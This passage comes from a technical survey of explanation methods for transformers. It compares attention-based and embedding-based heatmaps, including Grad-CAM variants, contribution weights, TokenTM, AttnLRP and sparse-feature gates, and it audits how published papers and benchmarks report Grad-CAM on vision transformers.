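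Chakraborty and colleagues then refined both sets of scores in the same way, partly by spreading them between patches with similar features. This raised the average overlap by 4.0 points for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for Seg4Diff, which then led on four of the six datasets. The first ranking therefore depended partly on how each method turned its scores into a mask.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

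Other choices can change a heatmap as much as the choice of tensor does. In each row of the table, the method reads the same kind of tensor before and after the change. The rows come from different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Change | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding background words to ConceptAttention's list, SD3.5 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Adding a caption and filtered stop words to cross-attention, Flux | 59.9 | 71.4 |
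| Using four noise levels instead of one in MMDiff | 63.8 | 78.9 |

Each gain is at least as large as the 11-point gap between attention outputs and attention entries in the Flux ablation with the softmax. The first row comes from Zhang and Zhang, who also found that ConceptAttention without background words scored 54.7 on SD3. Plain cross-attention scored 67.9 on the same model and images. In the second row, *RefAM* uses attention entries and matches ConceptAttention's overlap of 71.0 on ImageNet-Segmentation, but its precision is lower, at 87.9 against 90.5.

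A fair comparison should use the same model, image, noise level, list of words and layers for both tensors. Chakraborty and colleagues found that ConceptAttention's overlap on Flux rose and fell sharply from one layer to the next. Seg4Diff uses one selected layer and ConceptAttention averages over many, so comparing the two methods also compares two ways of choosing layers. Testing every layer with both tensors, and choosing the best ones on separate images, would remove this difference.

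Embedding and attention scores need the same processing after extraction, including any softmax over concepts, cutoff or refinement. Reporting both overlap and precision helps show whether a gap comes from the ranking of patches or from the cutoff. The methods should also use the same amount of computation, especially when one runs the model on many altered images.

A comparison of gradient-based methods has to use the same weighting for both tensors. The worked example of one attention head provides a way to check the comparison. If the entrywise scores computed from a head's attention entries differ from those computed from its value vectors in the last block of a standard ViT, the code has an error or the comparison has changed something besides the tensor.

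Finally, a comparison has to test both methods on the same question. The tests on diffusion transformers mostly measure whether a heatmap covers the named object, and a map can do so without reflecting how the model produced the image. Seg4Diff's blurring experiment comes closer to a faithfulness test, but it disturbs a whole layer rather than the patches a heatmap highlights. A direct test would disturb each map's highest-ranked patches by the same amount and measure how much of the named object disappears from the generated image.

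## Methods that combine attention with embeddings

A token can receive most of the attention weight and still contribute very little to a head's output if its value vector is short. Suppose a transformer is classifying a film review as positive or negative. One head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the words "great" and "dull" 0.1 each. With the value vectors in the table, the head's output is 0.8 × (−0.25, 0) + 0.1 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0.2, 0.2).

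| | First token | "great" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (−0.25, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Attention times length of value vector | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Contribution weight | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention times gradient for "negative" | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales:

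value-weighted norm = αᵢⱼ‖ṽⱼ‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i* gives token *j*, and ṽⱼ is token *j*'s value vector multiplied by the head's part of the output matrix, a step the example omits. Ranking by the norm moves "great" to first place. But the norm doesn't measure direction, so the first token ties with "dull", even though its vector points the opposite way from that of "great" and cancels half of the contribution from "great".

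Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction. They project each token's weighted vector onto the head's output oᵢ:

cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · αᵢⱼṽⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

These contribution weights sum to one across the tokens, and a negative weight means that a token's contribution points against the output. In the example, ‖o‖² is 0.08, so "great" gets 0.08/0.08 = 1 and the first token gets −0.04/0.08 = −0.5. A second version projects onto the combined output of all heads, so heads that add little to the layer also get less weight.

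The contribution weight is the entrywise attention score aⱼ(g · vⱼ) with the class gradient g replaced by o/‖o‖², where o is the head's output. It therefore measures how much a token contributes to that output, regardless of class. If the gradient of the score for "negative" is (−1, 2), the word "great" lowers that score despite having the largest contribution weight.

### Attention sinks

The first token in the example is an attention sink, a token that draws much attention but carries little content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71% of the attention on average but supplies only 14% of the attention layers' output. They list the same figures for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, so one set of figures may contain a copying error. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63% and 24%.

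Image tokens can be sinks too. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that take images as input. In the first two layers of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, masking the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention left accuracy on the question set GQA unchanged at 62.0%. Masking all image tokens in the first layer lowered the average score over four benchmarks and two models from 72.6 to 65.2, but moving all the attention on the image to one randomly chosen image token hardly changed performance. The early layers apparently need a sink for their attention, and it matters little which image token serves as one.

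The size of the attention weights was much more informative in layers 9 to 15. Masking the most attended 10% of image tokens in these layers lowered GQA accuracy from 61.95% to 54.09%, while masking the least attended 10% lowered it only to 61.93%. An attention map from these layers may therefore be a reasonable guide to which image regions matter, although a map from the model's first layer is not.

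Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that an attention sink at the first token does more than absorb spare attention. The token's value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors average about 0.2 with one another. When they shrank the first token's value vectors toward zero, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose steadily.

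Because the sink's value vector points in an opposing direction, the head's output is shortest when the sink takes most of the attention but not all of it. If the vector were merely short, the output would be shortest when the sink took all the attention. In the example, with the remaining attention split evenly between the two words, the output's length is 0.28 when the sink's weight is 0.8, falls to 0.10 at a weight of about 0.91, and rises to 0.25 at a weight of one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same kind of minimum in Llama. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights, which would otherwise push the output in a direction that most tokens share.

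### Testing contribution weights

For tokens other than the first, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in Llama's contribution weights. Attention times relative length explained 58%, and attention times the cosine explained 83%. Direction thus accounts for most of the variance that attention leaves unexplained, and Kobayashi and colleagues' norm omits direction. For the first token, attention explained only 8%, and length times cosine explained 73%.

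Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked tokens by each measure in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If a measure ranks tokens well, the rise should be large in the first test and small in the second. Contribution weights gave the best results in almost every comparison, raw attention usually gave the worst, and the value-weighted norm fell in between.

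The test favors contribution weights in two ways. First, setting a value vector to zero while leaving attention unchanged subtracts αᵢⱼṽⱼ from the output, the vector that the contribution weight measures. Second, the main test exempted sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The researchers see this as a failure of raw attention because sinks carry no meaning, but by the test's own rule it is a success, because raw attention found tokens the models need. Contribution weights are the better guide to which tokens supply content, but a token with a low contribution weight may still be necessary.

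They tested only language models that generate text, although the formula would work in a ViT.

### TokenTM

Contribution weights describe one layer and no particular class. TokenTM, a method for image classifiers, combines attention with embeddings across all layers and for a chosen class. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, objected that rollout and similar methods use attention weights but ignore what the value and output matrices do to each token. For a token embedding Eⱼ that a head transforms into Ẽⱼ, they compute a weight from the change in length and direction:

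Wⱼ = (‖Ẽⱼ‖ / ‖Eⱼ‖) × exp(cos(Eⱼ, Ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(Eₖ, Ẽₖ))

In each attention layer, TokenTM multiplies column *j* of the attention matrix by Wⱼ, then applies the gradients and adds the identity matrix, as GenAtt does. For each MLP, it uses a similar matrix, I + W, which leaves out attention and gradients. It starts from a diagonal matrix of the input tokens' lengths, multiplies it by each layer's matrices in turn, and uses the class token's row as the heatmap.

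On ImageNet-Segmentation with the DeiT classifier, TokenTM's maps had a mean overlap of 64.2% with the objects, compared with 61.6% for GenAtt's. In pixel-removal tests on ImageNet, the two methods scored less than one point apart. Wu and colleagues also tested the parts of TokenTM on ViT-B by adding them one at a time.

| Version | Overlap with object | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
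|---|---|---|---|
| No tracing across layers | 33.4% | 31.95 | 44.92 |
| With tracing | 58.3% | 16.98 | 55.25 |
| With tracing and length | 59.6% | 16.28 | 55.03 |
| With tracing, length and direction | 60.3% | 16.18 | 55.42 |

Tracing attention across layers, which GenAtt also does, accounts for about 25 of the 27 points gained in overlap, and length and direction account for the rest.

The small gain makes sense because the gradient of an attention entry already depends on the value vector. The objection by Wu and colleagues therefore applies to rollout and raw attention but much less to GenAtt. TokenTM also multiplies by the vector's length, so it counts length twice. If a head's value vector for one patch doubled in length, its actual contribution would double, but its TokenTM score would roughly quadruple.

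The direction factor is a weaker idea because it compares a transformed token with its original, and heads often move information into a new direction for later layers to use. Suppose one head maps (1, 0) to (2, 0) and another maps it to (0, 2). The factor exp(cos) is 2.7 for the first head and 1 for the second, so it favors the first even if the classifier uses only the second channel.

The factors also sum to 1 across all tokens, so with 197 tokens they average 1/197. Applied as written, the formula makes attention much weaker relative to the identity matrix than it is in GenAtt. These factors scale down a path's contribution twice if it passes through two attention layers, so the heatmap depends mostly on the class token's direct attention in each layer.

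### A test on text

Experiments on BERT test how much the gradient adds to attention alone. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, scored words in film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news articles (AG News). They multiplied each attention entry by its positive gradient, as in Grad-SAM, and averaged over layers and heads.

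Eggen and colleagues then divided the credit with Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each player the average amount it adds to all possible groups of other players. In the version that did best overall, the value of a group of words is the sum of their entries in the class token's row. Each word adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its entry in that row. The table shows the average fall in the model's output for the class when they masked the top-ranked words, where a larger fall is better.

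| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, class token's row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention times gradient, class token's row | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Grad-SAM (all rows) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The gradient increased the fall by roughly two thirds to three quarters, depending on the dataset. The second method roughly matched or beat SHAP on film reviews with one forward and one backward pass, whereas SHAP masks many combinations of words and runs the model on each. The choice of rows also mattered, since Grad-SAM uses the same products of attention and gradient but did much worse.

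Eggen and colleagues' other method, T-TCAV, combines attention and embeddings more directly. For each token, it takes the dot product of the embedding's gradient with a direction that represents a concept, such as stripes, and multiplies the result by the attention the token gets from the class token. In the last block, the gradient of a patch's embedding already contains its attention weight, so the score counts attention twice. They tested T-TCAV only on images, and had no measure that could show whether including attention improved it.

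### Sparse features as gates on attention

In the TU Wien master's thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) uses embeddings to correct GenAtt (called TransMM in the thesis). The embeddings first pass through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each one as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 49,152 features, of which at most 128 are active for any patch. Some features respond to recognizable things, such as fur or printed text.

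The method has four steps:

1. Compute the feature activations f of each patch in a few chosen layers.
2. Multiply each activation by the sensitivity of the class score to that feature, and add the products. With the dictionary as a matrix D and the embedding's gradient as G, the patch's score is Σₖ fₖ(DᵀG)ₖ.
3. Convert the scores into multipliers, or gates. The median patch gets a gate of 1, and a setting limits how large or small the gates can be.
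4. Multiply each patch's column in GenAtt's matrix by its gate, then continue with GenAtt as usual.

With a limit of 10 and medium sensitivity, a patch two units above the median gets a gate of about 5.8, and a patch two units below gets about 0.17.

Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, images from inside the digestive tract, and ImageNet. SaCo changes groups of patches separately and checks whether higher-scoring groups have larger effects. Faithfulness Correlation compares the total score of random sets of patches with the effect of removing them. Pixel Flipping is a deletion test on patches. The last column shows a control that shuffles the dictionary, so activations no longer match the right features.

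| Images and test | GenAtt | With gates | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, SaCo (higher is better) | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| X-rays, Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| X-rays, Pixel Flipping (lower is better) | 93.17 | 83.06 | 96.66 |
| Digestive tract, SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Digestive tract, Faithfulness Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
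| Digestive tract, Pixel Flipping | 94.50 | 92.82 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet, SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet, Pixel Flipping | 8.83 | 8.52 | 9.70 |

The gates improved all nine results, and every improvement was statistically significant except the one in Pixel Flipping on the digestive-tract images. This is good evidence that embeddings can add useful information to attention times gradient. However, Šula chose the layers and gate settings for each dataset using separate validation images, an advantage over GenAtt, which has nothing to tune.

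The evidence that the sparse features are responsible is much weaker. The sum in the second step can be rearranged:

Σₖ fₖ(DᵀG)ₖ = (Df) · G ≈ x · G

Df is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the embedding x, so adding up the features removes them from the formula and leaves almost exactly the embedding times its own gradient, the same entrywise weighting that HiResCAM uses. The autoencoders explained at least 89% of the embeddings' variance in every layer reported for the medical models and about 99% in most layers for ImageNet. Shuffling the dictionary replaces Df with an unrelated vector, so the control mainly shows that the gates need the right embedding. The thesis doesn't include a fairer control, which would compute x · G without the autoencoder.

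The same algebra helps explain the thesis's other ablations. Using the feature gradients without the activations was usually no better than plain GenAtt. The gradient-only score is the dot product of the gradient with one fixed vector, the sum of all dictionary entries, so it doesn't include the patch's own embedding. Using the activations alone helped a little, but they don't depend on the class.

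The features are still useful for investigating why a gate went wrong. In a photograph of a giant panda, a fur feature lowered the scores of the panda's fur. Another feature, for feathers and animal skin, reduced scores in 96% of the cases examined, and in pictures of vultures and eagles it lowered the scores of the birds themselves. The method needs a trained autoencoder for every layer it uses. Šula left a comparison with TokenTM to future work and did not test whether the maps help doctors.

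### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that continues back to the input. It divides relevance between attention and value vectors instead of using one to adjust the other. Nishankar and colleagues describe it as giving half of the relevance to each factor in the product of attention and values, O = AV.

For the head with attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the earlier worked example, the relevance to divide is 0.9 in the first output channel and 1.4 in the second. The first channel's output is made up of 0.6 from patch 1 and 0.3 from patch 3, so patch 1 receives 0.6 of the relevance and patch 3 receives 0.3. The second channel's output is made up of 0.6 from patch 2 and 0.1 from patch 3, so patch 2 receives 1.2 and patch 3 receives 0.2.

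| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from channel 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Relevance from channel 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Half to the value vectors | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Half to the attention entries | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| At the attention scores, before the softmax | −0.70 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Half of that to the keys | −0.35 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.21 |
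| Values plus keys | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The attention half still has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, which gives the attention score Zⱼ of patch *j* the relevance

R(Zⱼ) = Zⱼ (R(Aⱼ) − Aⱼ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

For patch 1, whose attention score is 1.79, this is 1.79 × (0.3 − 0.6 × 1.15) = −0.70. The total changes from 1.15 to −0.42 because the linear approximation includes a constant term, and the rule drops that term's share. The scores are products of queries and keys, so each again gets half. The keys' half goes to the patches, and the queries' half, −0.21 in total, goes to the class token.

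Apart from biases, the linear maps pass each patch's relevance on to its embedding unchanged. Writing rⱼ for the score before the softmax, patch *j* gets:

½ aⱼ(g · vⱼ) + ¼ aⱼrⱼ(g · vⱼ − g · o)

CDAM, the embedding-channel method with entrywise weighting, adds the same two terms, each with a weight of one. AttnLRP therefore gives less weight to the path through the queries and keys. On this head, CDAM's scores are −0.80, 1.76 and 0.50, and AttnLRP's are −0.05, 0.74 and 0.25. Both methods rank patch 2 first and patch 1 last, but only CDAM scores patch 1 as strong evidence against the class.

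Nishankar and colleagues classify AttnLRP as "attention-native" because its published rules require softmax attention. The label is sensible for deciding which models the method can run on but misleading for interpreting the heatmap, because the scores describe the input and half of the relevance at AV passes through the values.

### How to label a combined method

Methods that combine attention with embeddings could be given a third class, a separate label for each step, or a single label based on the tensor from which they read their final scores. The table shows what each label would have to describe.

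| Method | Used from the forward pass | Class signal | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAtt | Attention | Gradient | Class token's row of a token-by-token matrix |
| Contribution weights | Attention and value vectors | None | Token-by-token matrix |
| TokenTM | Attention and token embeddings | Gradient | Class token's row of a token-by-token matrix |
| GenAtt with Šula's gates | Attention and token embeddings | Gradient | Class token's row of a token-by-token matrix |
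| AttnLRP | Attention, values, queries and keys | Relevance | Input |

A third category, "combined", has a short name and makes clear that neither ordinary label fits. It works well in a survey with one column for the type of method. A loose definition would cover almost every method, because every embedding after the first block already contains the results of attention and every attention gradient depends on value vectors. A workable rule is to call a method combined only if its formula uses attention entries and embedding or value vectors from the forward pass as separate factors. Under this rule, TokenTM is combined, while GenAtt remains an attention-map method. Even so, the category would group contribution weights, which ignore the output class, with AttnLRP, which starts from the class score.

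Labeling each method by its final tensor puts it in a single category and agrees with Wall and colleagues' definition, which is based on what the method computes its scores over. The label also shows what a score describes, which is a pair of tokens in TokenTM's final matrix and part of the input in AttnLRP. The drawback is that GenAtt is labeled an attention-map method with or without Šula's gates. That label describes the gated version poorly, because the gates let embeddings change the heatmap substantially. On the X-rays, the gates could range from 1/50 to 50, so they could change the relative weight of two patches by a factor of up to 2,500.

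A label for each step takes more space but includes the information that the other two leave out. It also predicts a method's behavior better, because properties such as sensitivity to the class come from particular steps. For example, the rearranged formula for Šula's gates multiplies an attention map by something very close to an embedding-channel map, which only a step-by-step description shows.

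Papers should therefore describe each method's steps and give it a short name that identifies the final tensor and the other input. TokenTM would be "an attention-map method weighted by token length and direction", and Šula's method "an attention-map method gated by embedding times gradient". AttnLRP needs a different kind of name, such as "relevance propagation through attention and values, read at the input", because its final scores belong to neither tensor. Surveys can keep "combined" as a heading if they list each method's steps below it.

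## How papers and benchmarks use the name Grad-CAM

Few papers label their heatmaps this precisely. Wall and colleagues audited what papers report when they use Grad-CAM on vision transformers. On April 17, 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mention both. They kept papers openly available from the CVF archive of computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal IEEE Access. They then screened the remaining 550 or so candidates by hand.

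The final set has 175 papers. Wall and colleagues counted closely related methods such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM as Grad-CAM, and models such as Swin, CLIP and BLIP as ViTs. They left out papers that used only the original CAM. When a paper relied on an earlier adaptation for transformers, they added that earlier work too, so a few of the 175 come from other venues. They read every paper and recorded its venue, year, task, architecture, use of the heatmaps, and sources for the method.

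### What the papers cite

| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification of the adaptation, or an earlier adaptation that the paper follows | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier adaptation, with no clear statement that the paper follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

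Readers can't tell which tensor a heatmap comes from when a paper cites only the original Grad-CAM paper, because the original formula assumes a convolutional feature map. A citation of the library is more informative, since the library's documentation suggests using the normalized tokens of the last block for a ViT. The 17 papers that cite it probably show embedding-channel maps, although users can choose another layer. The citations don't identify the tensor for the 132 papers in the first, third and last rows of the table, about three quarters of the total.

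In 135 papers, the heatmaps are only illustrations. Another 17 papers use them for measurements, and 23 use them as part of a larger system, for example to propose object masks. A reader who reproduces one of those 23 with the wrong version of Grad-CAM will get different masks and final results as well as a different heatmap.

The audit used one search query and left out most medical journals, where heatmaps of this kind are common. Wall and colleagues judged papers by their text, so a paper counts as unclear if its author used well-defined code but didn't describe it. Some of the classifications required judgment. The audit measures how well papers report their methods and did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful.

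### Thirteen adaptations

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduce an adaptation or describe one in enough detail to classify, and the other 13 follow one of these. Most of the 13 adaptations have appeared in earlier sections, but four are new:

- Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP as RNN*, use nearly the same recipe as CLIP-ES to propose object masks.
- Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, apply the standard Grad-CAM formula to activations inside a ViT, with an image-text similarity score as the gradient target.
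- Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding*, multiply an attention map by its gradient.
- Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Generation with Adaptive Refinement for Camouflaged Object Detection*, do the same with cross-attention to get a first guess at where a camouflaged object is.

The table also includes SE-ViT, the lung-nodule classifier that Xue, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Vision Transformer for Lung Nodule Classification*. The last column shows how many papers in the audit follow each adaptation.

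| Adaptation | Tensor | Weighting | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ES | Embeddings, F1 | Pooled | 1 |
| *CLIP as RNN* | Embeddings, F1 | Pooled | 0 |
| Hao and colleagues | Embeddings, F5 or F6 | Pooled | 0 |
| Aravindan and colleagues | Embeddings, location unclear | Pooled | 0 |
| Ming and colleagues | Embeddings, location unclear | Entrywise | 0 |
| SE-ViT | Embeddings, location unclear | One weight per token | 0 |
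| ALBEF | Self-attention or cross-attention | Unclear | 8 |
| Chefer and colleagues | Self-attention | Pooled | 3 |
| Plug-and-Play VQA | Cross-attention | Entrywise | 1 |
| IteRPrimE | Cross-attention | Entrywise | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Cross-attention | Entrywise | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Attention, type unclear | Entrywise | 0 |
| Luo and colleagues | Attention, layer and heads unclear | Entrywise | 0 |

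The adaptations divide almost evenly between the two kinds of tensor, but 12 of the 13 papers that state which adaptation they follow chose an attention version. (The supplementary table lists two papers that follow Plug-and-Play VQA, one more than the main text.) The library's usual settings, in contrast, give embedding-channel maps. This split partly reflects the field, since all eight papers that follow ALBEF work on models that combine images with text, where cross-attention provides a separate map for each word.

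Even in this group, five adaptations don't specify exactly where their tensor is. The formulas also differ in ways the table leaves out. Plug-and-Play VQA sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by attention, while Zeng and colleagues set negative products to zero afterward. For a single attention entry, both give the same result because attention is never negative. Chen and colleagues' formula has no such step, so negative products can cancel positive ones when it averages over heads and words.

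### More than 100 maps from one model

The ViT-B/16 demonstration by Wall and colleagues produced 156 maps, 13 for each block. Five are blank or nearly blank because they use weights averaged over patch rows that have zero gradient in the last block.

The count of 156 is conservative. F2 and F3 have separate heads, and a user can sum the heads before or after the ReLU. Including both orders adds four maps per block, for a total of 204. Of these, 192 use a gradient. Taking the gradient from the class probability instead of the class score gives another 192 maps, for a total of 396. Entrywise weighting and averages over several blocks would add more.

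A paper could call any of these "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16". Wall and colleagues warn that authors could choose the most convincing map, deliberately or not, and that readers couldn't tell. An author who compares maps from several blocks and keeps the one that best covers the object is also selecting for agreement with human expectations. The map then isn't independent evidence that the model uses the object.

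### SE-ViT

SE-ViT classifies lung nodules in CT scans as benign or malignant. In their abstract, Xue and colleagues write that "attention maps generated by Grad-CAM" show how two attention mechanisms help the model focus on key areas. The wording suggests an attention-map method, but the formula that Wall and colleagues transcribe starts from a feature vector for each image token:

wₓ = (1/d) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aˣᵢ, and then map = ReLU(Σₓ wₓAˣ)

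Aˣ is the vector of token *x*, and d is its number of channels, so SE-ViT belongs with the embedding-channel methods. The sum over *x* removes the patch axis, so the printed formula can't produce a heatmap.

A toy example with three patches and two channels shows how many heatmaps might lie behind the formula.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
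| Gradients | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Token weight w | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token weight times summed values | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard Grad-CAM | 3.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Entrywise weighting | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The printed formula gives 0 × (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 2), which has only two numbers, although there are three patches. The last four rows show plausible corrections that give one number per patch. Patch 2 ranks first if the software displays the token weights or multiplies them by the summed values. Patch 1 ranks first under standard Grad-CAM, and patch 3 ranks first under entrywise weighting.

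The architecture narrows down where the tensor could have come from. Layer normalization subtracts each token's mean, so adding the same amount to all of a token's channels has no effect on the normalized token. In a standard ViT, every later step, including the classification head, reads the residual stream through a layer normalization. Adding the same amount to all of a token's channels in F5 or F6 therefore can't change the class score, so the token's gradients there must sum to zero across its channels. Token weights computed from F5 or F6 would all be zero, and so would the map.

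F1 and F4 follow a normalization, so this restriction doesn't apply to them. If SE-ViT otherwise works like a standard ViT, its token weights must come from one of these two points or from a tensor outside the list. The added squeeze-and-excitation module, which rescales parts of the representation, could change this if it reads tokens before normalization.

Multiplying the weights by the summed values would still be a poor correction at F1 or F4. A normalized token's channels sum to zero before the learned gains and biases are applied, so the product would depend mostly on those gains and biases.

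This weakens the claim about the attention mechanisms. A map of embeddings can show where a model has evidence for a class, but attributing that evidence to particular attention mechanisms would require a comparison with a model that lacks them. The reported classification accuracy of 0.863 is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the heatmaps.

### Four papers from medicine and biology

Four papers from 2025 and 2026, all outside the audited venues, show the range of practice in biomedical imaging. Each applies a method called Grad-CAM to a transformer.

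| Paper | Described source of the map | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AI to unveil cellular autophagy dynamics* | First normalization of the last block | Embeddings, F1 of block 12 |
| *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* | Output of the second-to-last block | Embeddings, F6 of block 11 |
| *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images* | Output of the last encoder layer | Embeddings, F6 of the last block |
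| *An Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Lung Cancer Classification* | Attention map of the last block, but also reshaped token embeddings | Unclear |

The autophagy and lung-nodule papers both explain that they avoid the last block's output because its patch tokens have no gradient. Their tensors are only one layer normalization apart, but the maps have different meanings. At the output of block 11 in a standard ViT, a patch's gradient is perpendicular to its own embedding, for the reason given earlier for CDAM. If xⱼ is the embedding of patch *j* and Gᵢ is the gradient at patch *i*, the pooled score before the ReLU is:

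scoreⱼ = (1/196) Σᵢ Gᵢ · xⱼ, where the term for i = j is zero

Each patch's score therefore comes entirely from the gradients of other patches, so the map shows which patches resemble directions that matter elsewhere in the image. At F1, the score also includes the patch's own term, which is only one of 196 but can be large if the class token attends strongly to that patch. The lung-nodule paper sensibly treats its maps as a qualitative tool rather than a validated measure of location.

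The skin-lesion paper takes its maps from the location that gives a blank map when the classifier uses only the class token. The maps can be valid if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for example by averaging them, so readers need to know how the model makes its prediction. The grid is only 3 by 3, which gives nine scores for the whole image.

The lung-cancer paper averages gradients over an attention map, which suggests an attention-map method with pooled weighting. But it also describes folding token embeddings into a 14 by 14 grid with D channels, and an attention matrix has no embedding channel axis. If the index in the formula runs over heads, the weighted sum is a token-by-token matrix, and the description doesn't specify which row becomes the heatmap. If the index runs over embedding channels, the formula is standard Grad-CAM and the word "attention" is misleading.

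### Grad-CAM in two benchmarks

The shared name causes more trouble when a benchmark reports a score for "Grad-CAM" and readers apply it to every version. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods on three vision transformers. The method it calls Grad-CAM is the attention version from Chefer and colleagues.

They also introduced SaCo, the faithfulness measure that Šula later used. SaCo sorts pixels by score and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average color and records how far the model's confidence falls. For each pair of groups, it then adds the difference between their total scores if replacing the higher-scoring group lowered confidence at least as much as replacing the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences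 gives a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose three groups have total scores of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Removing the group with a score of 5 lowers the confidence more than removing either of the others, so its score differences from them, 2 and 4, are added. Removing the group with a score of 3 lowers it less than removing the group with a score of 1, so their difference, 2, is subtracted. SaCo is the result divided by the sum of the three differences, or (2 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Random scores get an average SaCo of zero, whereas on several older tests random heatmaps did as well as some published methods.

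On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.114, below raw attention at 0.184 and rollout at 0.245. It stayed below both when Wu and colleagues used 5 or 20 groups instead of 10. Gradients can still help, since another test that combined the last layer's attention with its gradients in the style of GenAtt reached 0.378. Averaging the gradients first is the likely cause of Grad-CAM's low score, as it was in the segmentation test by Chefer and colleagues.

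The name also affected how Wu and colleagues grouped the methods in their benchmark. They classified Grad-CAM as gradient-based and concluded that attention-based methods are generally more faithful. The four methods they labeled attention-based average 0.312 on ImageNet. Grad-CAM also reads attention in their implementation, and it is one of the weakest methods that do. Including it lowers the average to 0.272, which is still the highest of any group, so their conclusion holds.

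Nishankar and colleagues (August 2026) also report Grad-CAM results for a ViT, but they compute them with pytorch-grad-cam from the F1 tensor of the last block. Attention rollout appears in both benchmarks and in the 2020 study by Chefer and colleagues, so it is a common point of comparison.

| Study | Tensor for Grad-CAM | Measure | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Attention | Overlap with object | 40.82% | 55.42% |
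| Wu and colleagues | Attention | SaCo | 0.114 | 0.245 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Embeddings | Pointing game | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Grad-CAM is worse than rollout in both studies that use attention and much better in the one that uses embeddings. The studies use different measures, which may explain part of the reversal but probably not all of it, because overlap and the pointing game both test localization. A survey shouldn't average these rows or treat them as conflicting results for one method, because they describe two methods. Someone choosing software needs the row for the method it implements.

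### The 2026 results for ViT-B/16

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on a convolutional network and seven transformers. They used 1,000 ImageNet images with object outlines and explained each model's predicted class. For Grad-CAM, they chose the layer for each architecture in advance rather than searching for the one with the best heatmaps.

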